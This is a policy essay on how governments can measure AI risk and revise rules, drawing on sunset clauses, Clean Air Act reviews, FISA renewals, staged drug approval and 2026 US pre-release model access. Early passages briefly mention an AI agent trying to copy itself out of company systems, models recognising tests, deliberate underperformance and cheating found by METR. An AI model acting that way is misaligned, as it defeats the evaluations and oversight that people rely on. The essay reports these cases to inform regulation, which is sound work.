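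Governments can avoid some of this delay by choosing responses that work whatever caused the job losses. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs to AI and people who lose them in a recession, so officials don't have to tell the two apart. A tax on companies that replace workers with AI would require them to. Colleges can retrain anyone who is out of work, whatever the reason, but they need to know which occupations will still be hiring when the students finish, perhaps two years later.

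### Rare and silent failures

A few quiet years reveal very little about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a regulator thinks there are two equally likely possibilities, that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year or that it has a 0.1 percent chance. Three years then pass without one. If the risk were high, the chance of three quiet years would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If it were low, the chance would be 99.7 percent. The regulator should now give the high risk a probability of

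0.729 / (0.729 + 0.997) ≈ 0.42.

Three years without an incident have lowered the regulator's estimate only from 50 percent to 42. Even that drop is too large, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each year, while most of those years would have involved weaker models than the ones companies are about to release.

Near misses are more useful because there are more of them. If an AI agent tries to copy itself out of a company's systems and fails, it does no damage, but its developer learns something important. Others may not learn of it unless the developer has to report it.

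A model that can recognise a test can pass it whether or not it would behave safely in real use. Evaluators therefore learn little from a pass, and repeating the same kind of test doesn't help. Evidence of how the model behaves outside tests may appear only after thousands of companies are using it.

Evaluators can look for evidence beyond test scores. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. This is better evidence than test scores alone, but it relies on the company's answers and on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is actually doing. METR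 expected more capable models to require considerable further work.

When a failure is silent, nobody knows how long the first part of the lag is. A stolen model could sit unused for years before someone turned it into a weapon. An agency can't rely on a forecast that looks a few months ahead to cover that gap, however often it repeats the forecast. Governments that want protection against such failures have to act on what models can do and on some longer-range judgement of how that could go wrong.

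### Ways to shorten the lag

Governments can speed up measurement by requiring people to report problems. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which give a country 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization if the outbreak could become an international emergency. Nuclear operators share a standard scale for classifying accidents, so nobody has to argue during a crisis about what counts as serious.

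AI incidents are harder to sort because a single one may involve hacking, biology and a company's internal security. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report some incidents, and GovAI recommends making sure the state receives enough information about the serious ones. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, reporting systems decay into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

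Evaluators inside AI companies can sometimes detect a problem before it does harm. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 and published its conclusions on November 5, far sooner than most official statistics are released. However, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

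A legislator therefore gets the conclusion quickly but can do little to check it, and may want a second opinion before doing anything expensive. Governments could avoid the delay of a second opinion by giving a few officials the right to see the full evidence in confidence.

Regulators can decide faster when they already hold emergency powers. The US Federal Aviation Administration used an existing power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after one crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. But another 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia more than four months earlier, and the agency acted only when satellite data and wreckage from the second crash pointed to a common cause. An AI regulator with the power to suspend a model could also act within days, but it could take months to connect two incidents. Suspending a model would also do little if its weights were already public.

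A regulator could have AI systems read every incident report on the day it arrives and look for patterns across companies. Nobody yet knows how far to trust such systems, though METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes work on measuring how effective automated monitors are. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

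### Measurement is getting harder

METR reported in its November update that AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Cotra, who works at METR, described an early case of this. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within two months METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she thought her prediction was much too low.

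However, the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the rate METR estimated in November, AI takes about 13 months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top. If a law had set a trigger at 20 hours, the model might already have passed it, or AI might have needed another seven months to reach it. By November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. That is close to Cotra's original prediction, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

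ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that the growth rate of time horizons is much easier to establish than the horizon of any particular model. Skilled people vary a lot in how long they take on the same task. If METR's task times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or more than four months of progress, but the doubling time would hardly change. This is a problem for lawmakers who want to use a time horizon as a trigger, because they would be relying on the less certain number.

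Longer tasks also take longer to test on people. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of work. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700 in two years, and a person working full-time would need more than a year to attempt one task of that length. Evaluators would have to estimate how long such tasks take people instead of measuring it, as METR already does for some of its longest tasks.

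METR has also begun to use tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. Experts can score such work without first timing a person on it, but a company can dispute a score it dislikes, so some of the time saved on measurement may be spent arguing about the result.

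## Whether reviews and sunset clauses lead to revised rules

A government can notice a problem in time and still leave its rules unchanged. Adaptive policy depends on a promise to revise them. Officials in other fields have made that promise for decades, so there is a record of how often they keep it.

### Promised reviews of American rules

In 1978 President Carter ordered federal agencies to review their existing rules periodically. President Reagan issued his own order in 1981, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to find unnecessary and burdensome rules. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) write in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* that every administration since Carter's has tried something similar. They add that agencies rarely measure a rule's actual costs and benefits in these reviews, and have mostly not made the reviews routine.

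It is hard to say what most of these efforts changed. McCray and colleagues found a public account of the results only for Bush's, and even in that case an economist who had advised both Reagan and Bush wrote that it was "difficult to pinpoint specific changes that resulted". In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had named 71 rules in need of adjustment, and it marked 23 of them for agencies to defend in writing. By 2004 the office had apparently dropped the exercise.

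McCray and colleagues looked for programmes that had done better. They found only 11 candidates in a summary of the reports that nearly 40 agencies had filed under Bush's order. Lawyers, agency staff and others suggested 12 more, and the researchers added nine government-wide initiatives, for a total of 32.

They then asked whether each initiative had really happened and had dealt with the substance of rules, not just paperwork. More than half failed this test. Six of the failures were policy statements promising to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept its promise. After they also removed agencies that changed rules without studying them, and agencies that studied rules without changing them, five programmes remained:

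| Programme | What starts a re-examination | Who gathers the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | A legal duty every five years | EPA scientists, checked by outside specialists |
| Air safety | Accidents and near misses | An independent investigation board |
| Drug safety | Reports of harm after approval | Mostly doctors who choose to report |
| Human nutrition standards | A new review, when someone pays for it | Expert panels at the National Academies |
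| Animal nutrition standards | A new review, when someone pays for it | Expert panels at the National Academies |

Five out of 32 can't be taken as a general success rate for review promises, because the search was informal and covered only initiatives that somebody had thought worth reporting. The true rate could therefore be lower, though the researchers may also have missed programmes that work without attracting attention. *Evidence-First Regulation* cites a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. According to the report's title, agencies "often made regulatory changes" after re-examining rules, but the auditors complained that agencies didn't consistently connect these reviews to their performance goals.

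All five programmes keep the people who assess the evidence apart from the people who decide whether to change the rule. Four involve the National Academies, a scientific body that guards its independence from the agencies that pay for its studies. Where McCray and colleagues could trace a programme's origin, the pressure for it had come from outside the agency.

Agencies have understandable reasons not to volunteer to review their rules. A company may ask why it should obey a rule that the agency might soon soften. Officials don't want a reputation for changing their minds, and some told the researchers that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones.

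Companies and campaigners fight hard over new rules, so it is more surprising that they don't demand reviews. At IRGC's 2016 conference, Kenneth Oye, one of McCray's co-authors, suggested that firms expect revision to make rules stricter, while regulators expect it to encourage demands for deregulation. McCray and colleagues add that campaigners may fear losing to richer opponents if a rule is reopened. If these guesses are right, few groups have a reason to push for planned revision, even though almost nobody objects to it in principle.

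### Air quality reviews

The Clean Air Act's review requirement covers six common pollutants, including particles, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Congress added the requirement in 1977 as a last-minute detail while the House and Senate were reconciling their versions of a bill.

The EPA soon fell behind the five-year schedule and kept missing it over the following decades. Several reviews began only after opponents sued and courts ordered the agency to proceed. But by 2009 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants and changed many of the standards. It tightened some and relaxed others, which suggests that the outcomes weren't fixed in advance.

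The lawsuits probably explain much of this. Because the duty is in a statute, anyone harmed by the delay could sue over the missed deadline. Outsiders usually can't sue to enforce an agency's own policy statement, which may be why the six promises of regular review had no effect.

Funding also helped. Congress gave the EPA significantly more for particle research than the agency had requested, and the National Academies advised on how to spend it. But Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University told IRGC's conference that research is often the weaker part of adaptive systems, and he included the air quality programme in that criticism.

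Between 1980 and 2009 the EPA changed the particle standard three times, or about once a decade. McCray and colleagues think a cycle longer than five years might be adequate because the science moves slowly and officials deliberate carefully. That is reasonable for air pollution but not for AI. METR estimated in November that AI time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, they would double nearly 17 times in five years. Even if an AI agency kept to the EPA's five-year schedule, it would be writing each rule for systems far beyond the ones it had studied.

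The EPA might have revised its particle standard even without a duty to review it, so it is also unclear how much credit the duty deserves. The White House budget office attributed about three quarters of the measured benefits of all American regulation to the Clean Air Act, and one analyst attributed 90 percent of those to controlling particles. Particle rules would therefore account for about two thirds of the total. Rules with such large benefits attract scientists, campaigners and lawyers whether or not the law requires a review. McCray and colleagues ask whether the EPA would otherwise have revised the standard as readily or as quickly, but they have no comparable standard without a review duty.

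### Investigators and panels with their own money

Air safety reviews follow events rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to examine every civil aviation accident, and it also studies near misses. It can't change rules itself, but it makes recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration and other authorities. It has issued over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the recipients have carried out more than 80 percent of them.

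The National Transportation Safety Board used to be part of the Department of Transportation. In 1974, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s, critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation agency and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations for fixing the doors. Congress made the board independent the following year.

This arrangement suits AI better than a five-year cycle because investigators can start work the day after an incident. The 80 percent figure needs caution, though, because it doesn't show how long the authorities took, and the board may avoid recommending things it knows they will refuse. The method also depends on investigators surviving accidents to study them, so it offers little protection against a first catastrophe.

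The nutrition programmes show that reviews can become less regular when they lose stable funding. Expert panels used to review the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years, and the National Institutes of Health provided core funding until 1995. Since then organisers have had to find sponsors for each review separately, and reviews have become occasional. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed funding from nine government agencies, two of them Canadian. Reviews of animal nutrition followed a similar course when their main sponsors cut their support.

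This is better evidence than most in the survey because the programme stayed much the same while its funding changed. It suggests that a legislature should fund a review when it passes the law, instead of leaving an agency to find the money later.

### What reviewers find when they look

A review is worth doing only if it is likely to turn up something new. Drawing on 28 published studies, Fraas and colleagues found that firms complied in unexpected ways with nine of 13 EPA rules, which suggests that reviews often will turn up something new.

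Fraas and colleagues give several reasons why the EPA's expectations went wrong. The agency usually assumes that firms will use technology that some of them already have, but firms then find something cheaper. Fuel prices change while officials are still writing the rule. Companies also supply much of the information, and they have a strong reason to object to an agency's cost estimate that is too low but little reason to object to one that is too high. Older studies suggest that the EPA overestimated costs more often than it underestimated them, but Fraas and colleagues consider that evidence only suggestive.

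A rule can still be good if companies comply with it in unexpected ways. If a power company meets a pollution limit more cheaply than the EPA predicted, the rule is better value than it seemed and the agency may have room to tighten it, but someone has to do a study to find out.

Few people go back to check what a rule cost after it took effect. Most of the studies cover only how firms complied or part of the cost, and very few estimate the total. Power plants dominate this research because they have to report detailed figures for each boiler. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) updates an earlier review, and the number of rules studied closely enough to include was still 13.

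Timing can mislead a reviewer as well. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, examined five of the most expensive rules on toxic air pollution from the late 1990s. They estimate that printing and paper plants made important emissions cuts after the EPA published its final rules but before they took effect. A reviewer who compared emissions just before and just after the effective date would miss these cuts and might conclude that the rules had achieved little.

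Fraas and colleagues therefore recommend that an agency plan the later study and identify the necessary data when it adopts the rule. A bill that two senators introduced in 2019 would have required this for significant rules. The same advice applies to AI, where companies hold most of the data and no equivalent of the boiler reports exists unless a law creates one.

### How a sunset clause changes who has to act

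When an agency skips a promised review, its rule simply stays in force. Under a sunset clause, the law ends if nobody does anything.

Normally, opponents of a law have to persuade both houses of Congress and the president to repeal it, and the law stays in place if they fail at any step. With a sunset clause, supporters need the same approvals to renew the law, or it expires. The clause can therefore end a law that would have survived a repeal attempt, even if support for the law hasn't changed.

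Suppose 40 of 100 legislators want to renew a law unchanged, 25 will support it only with an amendment that the first group rejects, and 35 want it to end. No proposal gets 51 votes. If the law has a sunset clause, it expires even though 65 legislators want some version of it, whereas a permanent law would stay in force.

When a law is due to expire, legislators may study how it has worked, then change it or keep it for good reasons. They may instead renew it by changing the date and little else. They may also fail to agree and let it lapse, so a lapse doesn't show whether the law was working. Adaptive policy works as intended only when legislators study the law, and a count of renewals and expiries can't show how often they do.

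### Texas

Texas has one of the longest records of sunset review. In 1977 it became the second American state to set up a commission to review its agencies and recommend whether to keep them. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission (2008) said its job was to review more than 150 agencies every 12 years. It holds public hearings and reports to the legislature. In most cases, an agency under review closes automatically unless legislators vote to continue it.

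The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it moved elsewhere or merged, about one for every six reviews in total. The commission puts the savings and extra revenue at $1.1 billion, and says the state has gained $17 for every dollar it has spent on the commission since 1985.

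These figures show that Texas carries out its reviews, which most of the federal initiatives did not do. A permanent commission whose only job is reviewing probably helps. But the commission is assessing its own work, and nobody knows which agencies the legislature would have closed without it. Texas Policy Research's *Understanding the Sunset Advisory Commission in Texas* criticises legislators for often reorganising failing agencies instead of abolishing them. That criticism is fair if the aim is smaller government, but reorganising an agency may be the kind of revision a review should produce if the aim is better rules.

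The deadline has also led to special sessions. In 2009 the legislature failed to pass the bill that would have continued the Texas Department of Transportation, and it needed a short special session to keep the department open, according to the Texas Comptroller. Much the same happened in 2017. The Comptroller's *The Texas Sunset Review Process* describes sunset legislation as the main reason for that year's special session and says that passing it was key to moving on to other topics.

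Few Texans can have wanted to lose their transport department, so the threat of closure made legislators act, but it didn't make them act carefully. Legislators can also attach demands unrelated to the agency to a bill they know has to pass.

### The Patriot Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces three controversial powers that Congress made temporary, two from that act and one from a 2004 law. The best known, Section 215, let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence or terrorism investigation.

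Congress first set the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and by 2011 it had extended them six times. One of these extensions changed the law. Investigators using Section 215 had previously only needed to state that they wanted records for an investigation. Congress now required them to give facts showing reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant, and it limited who in the FBI could approve requests for library records. Another extension was a single section in a defence spending act, which suggests that Congress did not study the powers carefully before renewing them.

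In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the government had been using Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. The controversy made a further extension difficult, and the powers expired on June 1, 2015. Congress renewed them a day later with new limits.

The leak gave legislators information that had not come up in public debate during the earlier renewals. The expiry date also mattered, because supporters of the powers needed new votes within two years and opponents could ask for limits in return. If Section 215 had been permanent, opponents would have needed a majority of their own to impose limits.

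The next attempt ended in deadlock. In March 2020 the House passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms, but the Senate and the president didn't approve the same bill. The powers expired on March 15, though investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before that date. Congress had not restored them a year later. EFF, a digital rights group, attributes the lapse to lawmakers' failure to agree on wider reforms.

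Over 15 years, the same three sunset clauses led to careful changes, quick extensions and a lapse, so the wording of the clauses can't explain the different outcomes.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an expiry date and has set a new one at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

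The 2024 renewal included more than 50 reforms, by the count of House Intelligence Committee Democrats, and wrote the FBI's internal procedures for searching Americans' data into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The new law may not have caused this drop, since the FBI already had the procedures before Congress made them law.

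Critics see the same renewal very differently. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, objects that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the real number of searches may be much higher. She adds that the 2024 act let the government compel help from a far wider range of companies. A renewal gives everyone a chance to change the law, including people who want to extend the powers the sunset clause was meant to limit.

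In 2026 Congress missed the deadline to renew the law after a series of short extensions. In April, votes on five-year and 18-month renewals failed, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal. The Senate declined to take it up, and Congress agreed to a 45-day extension, according to The Washington Times (2026). On June 11 the House rejected another short extension, and the law expired the next day.

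Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes the disputes over renewing Section 702. Some Republicans refused to renew the law unless it required agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. Other disputes had less to do with how the law works. Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, President Trump's temporary choice to lead the intelligence agencies, and wanted a permanent director first. A few days after the law expired, Trump said he wouldn't approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

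Before the deadline, the Speaker of the House warned that about 65 percent of the president's daily security briefing depended on the law. By July, hardly anyone in Congress seemed to be in a hurry. Roll Call suggests a likely reason is that the surveillance hadn't stopped. A special court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorisations stay in force until they expire.

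Companies might still refuse to cooperate. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some could conceivably argue that the government can no longer compel them. That argument would be difficult to make, because in 2008 the same court held that similar wording kept orders under an earlier surveillance law in force after that law expired.

The surveillance law was still lapsed in late November. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore it before the new Congress arrived in January. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought tighter limits, said he had never felt so close to real reform. The surveillance can continue until March 17, 2027, which may matter more than the expiry date in the statute.

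The grace period protects the public from a sudden gap in intelligence, but it also removes most of the pressure that the sunset clause was supposed to create. A harsher deadline would also be risky. Days before the law expired, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Had the president issued one, Congress could have ended up with less control over surveillance, even though the sunset clause was intended to give it regular control.

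### Whom a lapse should hurt

These cases suggest that legislators should think about who suffers when a law expires. Privacy campaigners could accept the end of Section 702, so a deadlock did them little harm and improved their bargaining position. If an AI safety law had a sunset clause, the companies it restricts would have the same advantage. They could escape the restrictions by preventing agreement on a new law, without having to show that the old one had failed.

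Legislators could put the expiry date on a permission instead of a restriction. If a law protected AI developers from certain lawsuits for four years, the developers would have to ask for a renewal, and they hold much of the evidence about whether the protection has worked. Staged approval of medicines uses a related idea. The developers would still choose which evidence to present, so the legislature would need someone independent to check it.

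Unlike a sunset clause, a review clause carries no risk that the rule will lapse by accident, but it may give nobody a reason to act on the review's findings. The same applies to the review duties in AI laws. The air quality case suggests a middle course, in which the rule stays in force and outsiders can go to court if the review doesn't happen.

The features that seem to go with action are easier to see when a case that has one is set beside a case that lacks it:

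| Feature | Where it was present | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure money for reviews | Research on airborne particles | Nutrition standards after their core funding ended |
| Evidence from outside the agency | Air accident investigations, and Section 215 after the 2013 leak | Early extensions of Section 215 |
| Someone who can force a review to start | Air quality lawsuits | Agencies' own promises of regular reviews |
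| A default that soon hurts someone able to act | Texas in 2009 and 2017 | Section 702 after June 2026 |

### How weak the evidence is

None of this proves that the features cause revision. McCray and colleagues chose five programmes that were working, then looked for what they had in common. Failed programmes may have had the same features. Congress may also give money, independence and legal deadlines to the programmes it cares about most, which officials would probably revise anyway. The Texas and surveillance cases add detail but no comparison group, and the surveillance renewals involved secrecy and partisan fights that few other laws attract.

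Research on adaptive policy fills few of these gaps, because most of it covers other topics. El-Taliawi and Goyal sorted the 312 publications in their review into eight themes. Four were about methods such as computer modelling, three were about applications such as water management, and only one was about governance. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms from four leading theories of how policies change. Only 15 publications used any, and some of those used them in an unrelated sense, as with "negative feedback". Just two examined how adaptive policymaking unfolds over time.

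This probably overstates the neglect a little. A paper can discuss politics without mentioning it in the abstract, and the search terms would miss much of what lawyers have written about sunset clauses. But the result fits the other evidence. Researchers have worked out in detail how to choose a trigger or map a sequence of measures, but have paid much less attention to whether anyone then changes the rule.

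El-Taliawi and Goyal argue that the procedures for revising policy can themselves hinder revision. Groups that take part in every review learn to steer it, and constant monitoring can produce more information than officials can use. Political entrepreneurs can also use a scheduled review to push plans they already had. Trump's attempt to tie Section 702 to an election bill is a crude example. It also suggests a drawback of frequent revision, since a law that must be renewed every year gives them that opportunity every year.

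Better evidence would come from comparing similar rules with different review terms. At IRGC's conference, Morgan pointed out that a federal country can treat its states as laboratories. If several American states passed much the same AI law, one with a sunset clause, one with a funded review and one with neither, researchers could see within a few years which states had revised theirs.

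## Staged approval of medicines and of AI models

Staged approval eases the evidence dilemma because a regulator lets a few people use a new product first and admits more only if the results look acceptable. People who would have benefited have to wait for that evidence, but a mistake at an early stage harms fewer people. Medicines regulators have worked this way for decades, and researchers have followed what happened to the drugs.

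### How a new drug reaches patients

A company usually tests a new drug in three phases. In phase 1, it gives the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients and gives a first idea of whether the drug works. In phase 3, the company compares the drug with the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

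Drug trials get larger with each phase partly because small trials miss uncommon harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial of 130 people has a 12 percent chance of including at least one such injury, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance.

Phase 3 can take years, and many cancer patients can't wait that long. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has therefore offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions. A company can start selling the drug based on a surrogate measure, such as whether tumours shrink, if the FDA thinks the measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirming trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

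The European Union has a similar scheme called conditional marketing authorisation. Each authorisation lasts one year and the company must apply to renew it, so it works rather like a sunset clause. An American accelerated approval, by contrast, stays in force until somebody ends it.

### What happened to cancer drugs approved early

Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed the cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. The FDA approves each use of a drug separately, so the 113 drugs had 167 approvals.

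| Status in August 2024 | Approvals | Median time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 3.8 years |
| Still awaiting an outcome | 34 (20%) | – |

The median times leave out the approvals that are still open, so the usual wait is probably somewhat longer.

The FDA based its original decisions on limited evidence. Among the approvals with a known outcome, the median trial behind the original decision had 130 patients, and about two thirds of the trials had no comparison group. In 84 percent of the trials, the main result was the share of patients whose tumours responded to the drug. On a scale that European cancer specialists use to rate how much a treatment helps, two thirds of the trials showed only a low benefit. Approvals based on those low-benefit trials had more than four times the odds of being withdrawn. That estimate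 is imprecise, but it suggests that regulators could have identified in advance which approvals most needed monitoring.

A conversion rate of 61 percent doesn't mean that 61 percent of the drugs help patients live longer. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on cancer approvals from 1992 to 2017, which found that only 20 percent of those whose benefit the FDA considered verified had improved overall survival. Some of the others may have helped patients feel better, but often nobody had checked. In more than half of all accelerated approvals, the confirming trial relied on a surrogate measure too.

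Naci and colleagues estimated the benefits and costs of early access for 178,708 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who received these drugs between 2012 and 2020. About 45 percent took a drug for a use that extends survival, and 17 percent took one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access gave the patients about 76,000 more years of life in total than waiting for the confirming trials would have, an average of roughly five months each. But three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. That figure was about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

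These figures depend heavily on modelling. The researchers had to infer from insurance claims which use each patient received a drug for, and projected survival from trial results. Still, the benefits varied so much between drugs that no plausible correction would make early access look worthwhile for all of them or for none.

Drug companies see the record more favourably. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients in ordinary care did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than on existing treatments. Most of the team work for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. They suggest that regulators may need to look beyond randomised trials to confirm a benefit in relatively rare conditions. Confirmation could then come sooner, but it would be less reliable, because outside randomised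 trials doctors decide who gets a new drug and may choose patients who would have done better anyway.

### Late trials and slow withdrawals

Companies often run the confirming trial late. Naci and colleagues report that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirming trial. Some of those approvals were too recent for a trial to have finished, but companies do have an incentive to delay. A company that is already selling the drug has to pay for a trial that might end its sales. It may also struggle to recruit patients, who can get the drug from their own doctor without the risk of being put in the comparison group.

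Starting the confirming trial before approval seems to get drugs that don't work withdrawn sooner. Among approvals that were eventually withdrawn, Tibau and colleagues found a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years if the confirming trial was under way at approval, and 7.3 years if it wasn't. The comparison is rough because it covers only 31 withdrawals, but an ineffective drug can reach many patients in an extra three and a half years.

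Twelve of the withdrawals were due to lack of benefit, and another ten to concerns about safety or effectiveness. In the other nine, the confirming data never arrived. Patients had been taking these drugs, usually for years, without the evidence that was supposed to justify the risk.

Tibau and colleagues note that some drugs have stayed on sale for months or years after a failed trial. In December 2010 the FDA moved to end its approval of Avastin for breast cancer. Genentech, the drug's maker, contested the decision, and patients pleaded for the drug at a public hearing. The approval ended in November 2011. By the time a regulator wants to withdraw a drug, doctors have built treatments around it and some patients believe it is keeping them alive.

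Congress reformed the system in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The reform also created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug when later studies fail to confirm that it works. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* calls the old procedure lengthy and says the new one is more transparent and lets companies appeal on a shorter timetable.

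It is too early to measure the reform's effect, because the FDA published its detailed guidance only in December 2024 and confirmation typically takes about three years. Withdrawals may already have been rising before the reform, since 24 of the 31 came in the five years to August 2024.

The reform applies just before approval, when the FDA has the most influence because the company still wants something from it. An AI regulator would likewise have the most influence before a developer releases a model. If it accepted a promise of later evidence, it would have to enforce that promise while the model was already earning money.

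### Government access to AI models before release

In 2026, AI models in the United States also began to go through release stages, most of them improvised. In May, President Trump rejected a draft executive order that would have required a 90-day government review of models before release. The Next Web reported that he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

He signed a much narrower order on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells officials to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses this test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government helps choose these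 partners, who are meant to use their early access to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

This resembles a drug trial in that a model goes first to a small group of testers, then to a larger group, then to the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. It also doesn't specify what a model has to achieve before it moves to the next stage, and it states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence.

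Ten days later, the government used compulsion anyway, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of the same model. The ban targeted foreigners, but the whole public lost access. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic worked with regulators and added a classifier, a filter that screens requests to the model, to block attempts to exploit software flaws. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the department lifted the controls and access began to return on July 1. The episode took 19 days.

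The US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on June 26 it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default, the risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reported. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8.

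The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the president, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much closer to Republicans, had already described the order as a de facto preapproval regime in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security points out that a compulsory permit would need a statute behind it, and the order doesn't invoke one. The arrangement therefore seems to rest on export law and on companies' memory of what happened to Anthropic.

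Very little of this has produced evidence that outsiders can use. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, called the approvals "almost vibes-based". Khan blamed a lack of preparation, since the government hadn't hired the experts it would need.

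Secrecy about a model's hacking ability is easier to defend than secrecy about the rules, because a published test might help attackers. Tibau and colleagues could count the FDA's mistakes because the agency publishes what it approved, when, and on what evidence. Nobody outside the government could do a similar study of the AI decisions of summer 2026, so the next administration may have little to learn from them.

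### Voluntary delays

A company can also choose to hold models back. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

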